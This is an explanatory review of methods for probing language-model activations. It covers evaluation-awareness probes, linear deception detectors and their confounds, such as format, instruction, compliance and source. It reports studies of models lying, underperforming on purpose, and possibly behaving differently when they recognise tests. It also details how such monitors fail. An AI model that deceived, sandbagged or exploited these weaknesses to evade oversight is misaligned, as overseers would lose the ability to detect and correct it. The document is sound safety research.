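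The steering experiment shows that the direction can affect the model's answers, which neither the plot nor the detector could show. When Wang and colleagues added the direction at layers 39 to 55 while the model responded to option prompts, the share of lies rose from 0 to 40%, and another 8% of responses broke the required format. This does not show that the direction represents deception, however. The threat made the model lie, and reproducing the threat's internal effects could make it lie too, whether those effects represent danger, an instruction to lie or a plan to deceive. In one example, the steered model's reasoning includes "maybe they want me to lie in this case", which sounds more like guessing at an instruction than pursuing a goal of its own.

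Steering may also have caused some of the false answers by disrupting the model generally, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time. In two of the three further examples in the appendix, the model reached the honest answer in its reasoning and then gave the opposite one. Wang and colleagues interpret this as unfaithful reasoning, but steering strong enough to disrupt the final answer would look the same. They report no comparison with steering along a random direction at equal strength.

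A second experiment, on role-play, is better evidence of control. The model played characters with something to hide, such as a contractor who ignores load-bearing requirements. The direction came from contrasting an instruction to be honest with the option to lie. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the replies from 0 (truthful) to 1 (deceptive). Adding the direction lowered the average rating from 0.70 to 0.59, and subtracting it raised the average to 0.83. Because adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, the changes are harder to attribute to disruption. The ratings themselves are less convincing, since one steered reply received 0.95 even though the contractor partly confessed by joking about having removed some support beams.

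An appendix shows the threat and neutral plots across the layers. True and false statements stay apart in the final layers with the neutral prompt, but with the threat prompt they first separate and then move back together, which Wang and colleagues suggest may reflect the model's "internal conflict or moral dilemma".

A mixture of lies and honest answers could produce the same picture. Suppose the late layers encode the answer the model is about to give, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. If the model is always truthful, true statements average +1 and false ones −1. If it lies 60% of the time, the averages are −0.2 and +0.2, and the clusters largely overlap even though no single run contains a conflict. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the difference between true and false statements reversed in late layers when models were instructed to lie, as this account predicts if a model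 lies almost every time. Another possibility is that the difference persists under threat but becomes too small to appear in the first two components. Training a probe on all the dimensions could test this.

### Paired differences without their average

PCA on paired differences has another pitfall. Subtracting each statement's neutral activation from its threat activation removes whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic. The average of these differences, δ, is the average effect of the threat. But standard PCA first subtracts the average, so it removes δ and finds the direction along which the effect varies most across statements.

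The differences (4, 1), (4, 2), (4, −1) and (4, −2) all include a shift of 4 along the first axis. Centring them subtracts their average, (4, 0), and leaves (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, −1) and (0, −2). The first principal component then points along the second axis, at right angles to the shift. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the extreme case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly, but centring them leaves only zeros, so PCA has no first component to find.

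Wang and colleagues took their method from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The original method avoids the problem by multiplying every other difference by −1. The example becomes (4, 1), (−4, −2), (4, −1) and (−4, 2). The mean is now (0, 0), so centring changes nothing, and the first component follows the first axis, which has a variance of 16, compared with 2.5 on the second. Zou and colleagues also describe a version that pairs unlabelled examples at random, so the differences point both ways without being flipped.

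The flips matter in practice because the centring may be hard to notice in the code. panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted from Zou and colleagues' code, subtracts the mean from its input before running PCA. The formula in Wang and colleagues' paper has no alternating signs. Their code may have included them, since they cite the original method. If it didn't, their direction describes how the threat's effect varied between statements, rather than the effect common to all of them.

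Im and Li compared the average difference with the first principal component of the differences by using each to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours. The average did better on all seven. On refusal, the steered model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the average and 64% with PCA. On self-awareness, the figures were 80% and 32%. When they plotted the activations for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the two groups differed in a direction almost at right angles to the PCA direction. Im and Li attribute the PCA method to Zou and colleagues, but the formula Im and Li use also omits the alternating signs, so the results are better evidence against centring the differences than against the original method.

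There are other ways to keep the average:

- *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a version that subtracts each pair's own midpoint. Each pair then contributes two vectors pointing in opposite directions, so the overall average is already zero. The same framework offers PCA on the raw differences, which loses δ if the PCA routine centres its input.
- A researcher can skip the centring. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) describes a widespread "folk theorem" that the first direction then nearly matches the average when the average is large.
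- The simplest option is to use the average difference and leave PCA out.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still centres the differences, then combines their leading components and rescales the result to the length of the average difference. The direction of the resulting vector therefore comes from how the differences vary around their average, not from the average itself.

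An average does not show what caused it. Zou and colleagues note that their reading method provides evidence only of a correlation between activations and a concept. A small fraction of their runs were also much less accurate than the rest. They attribute this to small samples in which PCA's first component had captured a superficial feature.

### Curves that appear in random data

Researchers also use PCA to plot how an activation changes from layer to layer or over a long response. PCA can produce smooth curves from pure noise, so a path that bends smoothly from one region to another does not by itself show that the model went through stages, such as working out the truth, hesitating, and then committing to a lie.

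Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, in which each position equals the previous one plus a random step. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for a fixed share of the variance:

share of component k = 6/(π²k²)

The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, although the walk has no preferred direction. From these figures, a reader might well mistake the process for an essentially two-dimensional one.

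The shape of the plot is just as predictable. After t of n steps, the position on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). If θ = πt/n, the first two coordinates are proportional to cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, and the path is a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to the predicted curves.

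Waves of this kind also emerged when a pull towards the centre kept the walk from wandering off. They arise because positions close together in time resemble each other, and how much two positions resemble each other depends mainly on the time between them. Many kinds of smooth data have this property, including signals that change gradually over a text. Neuroscientists have faced similar problems in brain recordings. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that PCA optimises particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

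An activation's path through a language model resembles a random walk in that each layer adds an update to a running total. The updates are not random, so the mathematics of random walks does not apply exactly. Still, a smooth arc or a large share of variance in two components is weak evidence for stages of thought, because random walks can produce both. A researcher can simulate random walks with the same number and size of steps, run the same PCA on them, and look for features of the real path that the simulated ones lack.

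A clear trend from one end of the plot to the other may have a trivial cause. If a random walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component captures the drift and the remaining components behave as they would without it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the PCA variances of the training path of ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with drift. In a long response, anything that changes steadily with position in the text could cause the drift.

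## Separating the concept from the format of the prompt

If two sets of prompts differ in format as well as in the concept under study, both PCA and averaging return a mixture of the two differences. Researchers introduce this confound when they choose where the prompts will come from, before they record any activations. Research on evaluation awareness, the claim that models internally register when someone is testing them, illustrates the problem. The claim matters for safety because a model that behaved well only during tests would make the tests misleading.

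Researchers usually take their "evaluation" prompts from published benchmarks and their "deployment" prompts from records of people using chatbots. Many benchmark questions are multiple-choice and follow a rigid template, while people write to chatbots more conversationally. A probe that separates the two sets may have detected only the template.

### What the first probe studies found

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built their main probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from questions such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated. They added each of the two possible answers to the question, recorded the activation at the answer, and used the difference between the two answers' average activations as the probe's direction. They then tested this direction on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels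 prompts as testing or deployment.

The probe's AUROC was 0.816. A classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.584, one that counted special characters reached 0.598, and random directions reached 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and was not just relying on spurious correlations.

Nguyen and colleagues next scored prompts from four datasets that researchers use to test models for deception. In the violin plot, 100% of the prompts about insider trading fell on the test-like side of the threshold, as did 94% of those about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of those from the AI Liar dataset. They inferred that models may recognise many deception tests as artificial. But they noticed that test-like prompts often contained more formatting, and that ordinary users'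 maths questions scored as test-like when they resembled benchmark items.

When the model was told to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, steering along the direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a prompt suffix about deployment recovered 83%.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they found the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction. They reported that this distance grew with model size according to a power law, which would allow researchers to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. They excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected that benchmark data had leaked into their training. One model's score depended heavily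 on its chat template, the markup placed around each message.

### Crossing context with format

Let c be the shift that an evaluation context adds to the average activation, and f the shift that benchmark format adds. The usual comparison subtracts casual deployment prompts from benchmark evaluation prompts, so it gives c + f, and more prompts of the same two kinds can't separate the terms. A crossed design adds the two missing combinations. If m is the average activation for casual deployment prompts, the four averages are:

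| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | m + c + f | m + f |
| Casual format | m + c | m |

Averaging over the two formats before subtracting removes f:

context effect = ½[(m + c + f) + (m + c)] − ½[(m + f) + m] = c

In the earlier PCA example, the usual comparison gave (4, 0.5), which was almost entirely the effect of format. The crossed comparison would give (0, 0.5), the effect of the concept alone. If the concept has a different effect in each format, the crossed comparison averages the two effects, so computing each one separately is also useful.

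Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset with these four cells. The dataset started from the usual contrast between exam-style questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and people's opening messages to ChatGPT, taken from the ShareGPT collection. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the messages 113. To stop a probe from telling the two apart by length, Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 bands and sampled as many messages from each band as there were questions in it, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

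The language model DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote suitable user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, and was instructed not to mention a test. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dialogue reasoning benchmark.

Devbunova recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt and trained two kinds of probe. The standard probe learned only from the usual contrast, and the crossed probe learned from all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24:

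| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | ShareGPT, via DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by format in every cell and at every reported layer, from 8 to 31. Tone does not explain this pattern, because when DeepSeek-V3 made the requests formal and impersonal but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations.

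Another confound at first hid part of the effect. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an answer to some of the rewritten questions, and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94–95%.

### Did the crossed probe learn context or source?

The algebra above assumed that the cells differ only in context and format. But each cell also has its own source, which may leave traces in vocabulary, topic and style. If s is the shift that a source adds, the crossed comparison returns

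c + ½(s_exams + s_MuTual) − ½(s_ShareGPT + s_rewrites)

The source terms would cancel if every source supplied both evaluation and deployment prompts. No source in Devbunova's dataset supplies both, because all of the deployment prompts began as ShareGPT messages and none of the evaluation prompts did.

The conversational tests are the weakest cell in the design. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each MuTual dialogue and describes the result as a proxy for a conversational evaluation. Without the rest of the dialogue and the question about it, the prompt contains little evidence that it is a test. The opening line of a scripted conversation also differs from a request to a chatbot, so a probe could identify all the test prompts without representing evaluation, by combining a direction for scripted dialogue with one for original exam questions.

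Devbunova tested the crossed probe on a random 20% of the pooled prompts. A probe that had learned the sources would do as well on this test as one that had learned the context, because the same sources appear in the training data.

Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and both probes classified every prompt as deployment. Since the prompts come from evaluations, the crossed probe may have failed to generalise to new sources of tests. But a harmful request can look just like a message from a malicious user, so the model may not have registered these prompts as tests. In that case the probe would have been right about the model and wrong only about the prompts' origin. We can't tell which explanation is correct from this dataset, because its labels record only where the prompts came from.

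### Keeping the task and changing its description

Building the direction from matched pairs avoids the source problem, at least at that stage, because both prompts in a pair contain the same task. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs that differed only in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested the resulting direction in six models on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

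Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their two test sets, MASK and WildChat, differ in topic, style and length. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the training pairs hold style and content fixed. But a direction for "evaluator" may also respond to formal or exam-like language, and the test sets may differ in how much of it they contain. The test sets need the same matching as the training pairs. Heidari and colleagues also compared their probes with random directions, but that control can't rule out a direction that responds to style.

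They also checked whether the probe's score predicted how clearly the model's written response mentioned being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions. This is weak evidence against the probe because at least 93.9% of each model's responses received the lowest score for mentioning a test, which left little variation to predict.

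The wording of matched pairs also affects the results. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of deployment, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped each pair around identical tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair.

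One description of a monitored trial gave a correlation of +0.94 when the deployment prompt described an agent midway through a job, and −0.82 when it described a private everyday chat. This effect of wording was repeatable, although correlations across four models are usually fragile. When Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the test items, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples. Both signs also appeared in two other model families.

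These results help explain a disagreement about scaling. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no general power law. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, while in Qwen 2.5 it rose and fell irregularly. Noël's 36 pairs produced trends as positive as the one Chaudhary and colleagues reported and as negative as Manek's, so the two studies' results could differ without any real difference in how evaluation awareness scales. When Noël applied the one correction he could to the positive trend, subtracting the gain expected from picking the best layer, the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56.

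All of these scaling results, and the validation in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), rely on the same SAD prompts as Nguyen and colleagues' probe. The testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier to distinguish them using only which words each prompt contained, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" predicted testing, while "write" and "me" predicted deployment.

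The word classifier had the advantage of training on SAD's own labels, so its score can't be compared directly with a probe's. But its score shows that the length and special-character baselines missed most of the difference in surface form. Noël also rebuilt Manek's directions after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as "evaluation". These meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as distance from 0.5.

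### One ability or several?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models. When the models were asked whether conversations came from an evaluation, the highest AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the highest was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Its answers mostly followed the format, as the standard probe's classifications had.

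Nayan and colleagues also took directions from a separate set of contrasting prompts and tested them on the crossed prompts in ten Gemma models. Using separate prompts gives better evidence of a signal beyond format than randomly splitting Devbunova's own data. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer but only from 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers, so choosing the best layer may have inflated the results. The source differences between Devbunova's cells also remain a possible confound.

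In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues altered the SAD prompts and found that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at classifying them fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. They concluded that the internal representation does not depend on format. However, the alterations added the same text to testing and deployment prompts, such as a request for an answer in a particular data format or a statement that a test was under way. The testing prompts were still multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were still user requests, so the probe could have relied on the same surface differences as Noël's word classifier.

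Only one of the 15 correlations between the six measures was significant. The better a model was at recognising evaluation conversations, the less its responses to harmful requests changed with the framing (ρ = −0.79). Nayan and colleagues concluded that "evaluation awareness" covers at least three weakly related things: an internal signal, a model's ability to classify prompts when asked, and how easily rewording changes its classifications.

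Unreliable measurements could also produce weak correlations. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. For probes built from a single pair of descriptions, Noël estimated reliability at 0.012 to 0.263 in three model families. Even if those real differences were perfectly correlated with another measure that had no error, the probe scores' correlation with that measure would be only 0.11 to 0.51. Reliability may be higher in Nayan and colleagues' more varied set of models. The correlation between the probe scores and the models' classifications of conversations was −0.11, which could mean either that these are separate abilities or that the probes measured one of them badly.

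The probe ranked the models differently depending on the wording of the descriptions, so testing more prompts would not solve the problem. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine pairs of descriptions if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest, and more if they differ less.

### Labels for what the model recognised

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label each prompt by whether the model recognised it as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Without a system prompt, the symbol appeared in 91% of responses to MMLU but only 0.7% of responses to IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. If the symbol tracks recognition, labelling every IFEval prompt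 "recognised as a test" would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

The symbol never appeared on HarmBench under the same conditions, which is consistent with Devbunova's crossed probe being right about the model. But before this training, the model's reasoning on 14% of the HarmBench prompts had included the possibility that it was being evaluated, so the symbol may miss some cases of recognition.

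Donnelly and colleagues then used the symbol as the label for ten linear probes, all built from the original model. Four were directions derived from contrasting prompts, including pairs like those Heidari and colleagues used. None recovered the label reliably. Training the model to produce the symbol may have changed its activations, which would make probes from the original model less accurate. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a direction that separates benchmarks from chat logs will also detect which prompts a model recognises as tests.

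### How to build a better contrast

1. Decide what the label records. The origin of a prompt, a statement in the prompt that a test is under way, and the model's recognition of a test need different labels.
2. List the rival cues, including length, layout, tone, topic, vocabulary, source, chat template, and whether a person or a model wrote the text. Then train a classifier on word counts alone. If it separates the two conditions, the probe could be using the same words.
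3. Cross the cues that can vary independently and match the rest. Each source should supply prompts for both conditions, for example by presenting the same requests and the same exam questions in both formats and both contexts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real tasks from staff at the UK's AI Security Institute to separate the effect of the task from that of the environment in which the model performs it.
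4. Write several versions of any sentence that states the condition, and report the score for each version.
5. Hold out whole sources. A probe trained on MMLU and ShareGPT could be tested on ARC and WildChat, with the format crossed in the test set too. If its accuracy falls to chance on the new sources, it had probably learned to recognise the old ones.

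## Testing whether a lie detector follows the lie

A probe trained to distinguish lies from honest answers may have learned a confound instead of lying, such as an instruction to lie, an answer that the model would not normally write, or a role that it is playing. A dissociation test uses cases where lying and the confound predict opposite scores. For example, if the model answers honestly despite an instruction to lie, a probe for lies should give the answer a low score, and a probe for instructions to lie should give it a high one.

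### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game around this idea. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could have learned either. With a rival, they are opposites. Reversing every label turns each correctly ranked pair into an incorrect one, so on rival trials

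AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. On rival trials, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for the truth of 0.006, so it ranked nearly every pair by the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on both kinds of trial, recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples and may have decoded a copy of the bit left over from the prompt, but its result shows that the truth was still decodable. A researcher who mistook the first probe for a truth probe might have concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

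Ordinary validation would not have exposed the problem. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu varied the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, Jayabahu compared two probes that differed only in that one was trained on that wording and the other on a reference wording. Both had 100% accuracy on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs for the truth on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

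### Apollo Research's probes

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) set the pattern for much of the later work. The researchers paired each simple factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. They inserted the statement as Llama-3.3-70B's response in both cases, then trained a linear probe to tell the cases apart. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe's input might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. The label therefore recorded which instruction the model had received, and the model never chose to lie.

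The probe was tested on responses that Llama wrote itself, in situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses triggered it, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

The probe responded far less to ordinary chat than to the test scenarios, but Apollo Research acknowledged that it might partly detect text about deception instead of deceptive text. It fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. Such confessions help distinguish the two explanations because they are about deception but are not deceptive, and in these cases the probe responded to the topic. It also fired on some other honest responses for no obvious reason.

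A second probe, trained on role-play, separated deceptive responses from honest ones well but not from ordinary chat. A third probe, which used activations recorded after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", separated deceptive responses from chat almost perfectly. A lie detector needs to pass both comparisons, and an AUROC from only one of them can miss failures on the other.

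### Intent, or an instruction to deceive?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 instruction-based probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying four choices. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
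| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

One argument is that the probes must detect deceptive intent, because new statements change only the content while new prompts change the kind of deception. But the training labels are based on the instruction, so the choice of instruction would matter a great deal whether the probes detected an intention, the meaning of the instruction or just its wording.

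Some prompts asked for different kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment or forged evidence, while others worded the same general demand differently, from "Always tell lies" to a long paragraph about being an unreliable source. If probes detect intent, rewording the same demand should make little difference. A researcher could check this by splitting the 70.6% into variation between kinds of deception and variation between phrasings of one kind. The percentage also depends on which prompts the researchers tried, since a more varied set would explain a larger share.

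Some deception probes still work when the wording or language of the prompt changes, so they are unlikely to depend on particular words. Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on 16 kinds of deception, using new wording to ask for each. The probe for the matching kind ranked in the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe worked across languages even after the researchers had padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, although it transferred less well between model families. But Natarajan and colleagues again told the model to deceive, so a probe that detects the meaning of that instruction would have passed their test too.

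To separate intent from instruction, researchers need models that disobey. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree when half of the trials use each instruction:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials when instructed to be honest and 68.8% when instructed to deceive, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on whether the model lied on 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the two sets of labels were identical and no analysis of those trials could separate them. If a model obeys 99% of instructions to deceive, a researcher needs about 2,500 trials with that instruction to collect 25 honest answers.

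Jayabahu tried this test with five wordings of the instructions, holding out one at a time. Only two wordings gave at least 25 answers of each kind. On those two, the instruction-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080 for detecting the actual lies. Both are far from reliable lie detection, but two small, contradictory results are weak evidence.

Jayabahu also inserted responses that did not state the bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and wordings. One could object that the model intended to lie and the inserted text prevented it, but that objection is harder to make when the model wrote an honest answer itself.

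In one example, Natarajan and colleagues told Gemma to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe classified the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified it as honest. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the MASK questions about known facts, many of which involve such roles, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

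### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of failure systematically. They had three models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist asked about the Moon landing. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant says by default.

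In this dataset, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. A further test removes that clue by inserting both answers after the same character prompt. The true answer is then the less expected of the two and goes against the role.

Three further tests each set truth against a single rival:

- *Likelihood.* The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, until the false answer becomes far more probable than the true one.
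- *Persona belief.* The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with Nora.
- *Compliance.* The model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, (13), breaks the rule, and the wrong answer, [11], follows it. Other items reverse the brackets.

The earlier probes differ mainly in their training data. The probe from *Did you lie?* (2026) reads the model's activations while it answers the title question about its previous response. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

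| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat responses | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Apollo Research's instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo Research's role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
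| Instruction pairs from *Representation Engineering* | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Follow-up question from *Did you lie?* | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt (the DolusChat dataset) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
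| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well when the two answers followed separate prompts, but several did much worse when both followed the same prompt. The follow-up probe's AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. It was 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so the insertion was not the main cause of the drop.

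On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more honest. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on two other tests, so its high score here is not good evidence that it tracks honesty. Compliance can therefore override truth in a probe's score, at least in arithmetic with brackets, but these results don't measure how much of each probe's earlier success came from compliance. The pattern also varied by model. On Gemma 3 27B, the DolusChat probe scored 0.989 on the same test.

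von Klinski and colleagues trained their own linear probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in positive and negative sentences. To these they added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, such as "No" to whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted both answers and labelled each by whether it was correct. The wrong answer was then both obedient and far more likely, so neither property could help the probe find the truth.

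Perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are unsurprising, since the training data targeted those two confounds. The character test is better evidence because the probe wasn't trained on characters. The probe's average AUROC on that test was at least 0.900 for all three models, though it fell to 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the wizard's prompt.

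The researchers expect to find more confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on all three single-rival tests but only 0.171 with the same character prompt. Either a combination of the three rivals or something else must have caused the low score.

### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

Transfer tests are a weaker check. The researcher trains a probe on one kind of deception and tests it on another, hoping that the confounds differ between them. In the QwQ-32B study, every lie in the detector's test occurred under the same threat, so the test could not provide this kind of evidence.

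*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B: instructed, where the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive, and spontaneous, where the prompt only gave it a reason to deceive. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. When probes were trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, the best AUROC was 0.918. The directions for the two settings had a cosine of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 expected by chance, so they were related but far from identical.

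Probes trained on instructed examples to classify the type of deception transferred poorly to spontaneous deception. They correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

The shared part may be a conflict between the response and the system prompt rather than an intention to deceive, since every system prompt in both settings stated the relevant fact. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 just before the model began to respond, so if the model had already planned to deceive, the probe barely detected it.

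A probe can also reverse its ranking when it is applied to a new dataset. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's false denials that it knew how to carry out hazardous tasks. At the deeper of two layers, six types of probe had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually ranked the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Safety training encourages models not to share such knowledge, and a probe that tracked compliance with that training would make this mistake. A new probe trained on part of the dataset reached 0.95, so the activations did differ between the lies and the truthful answers. However, the new probe could have learned to tell denials from admissions without detecting lies.

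A probe's measured accuracy also depends on how activations are averaged. In an informal experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a researcher trained probes on role-play and tested them on 912 responses to capability-test questions, in some of which the model deliberately underperformed. Averaging activations over each whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, and averaging over the last four tokens gave 0.577. Replacing each response with a fixed sentence containing the same answer raised the whole-response AUROC to 0.428 and lowered the last-four-token AUROC to 0.385. Format therefore had opposite effects under the two rules, which a researcher who tried only one would have missed. A score based only on which dataset each question came from had an AUROC of 0.946, far higher than that of any probe.

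### Harmless requests with a harmful form

Detectors of malicious requests have a similar problem. Researchers had found that harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters in plots of activations, and had trained classifiers to tell them apart. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated a request's meaning from its form by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

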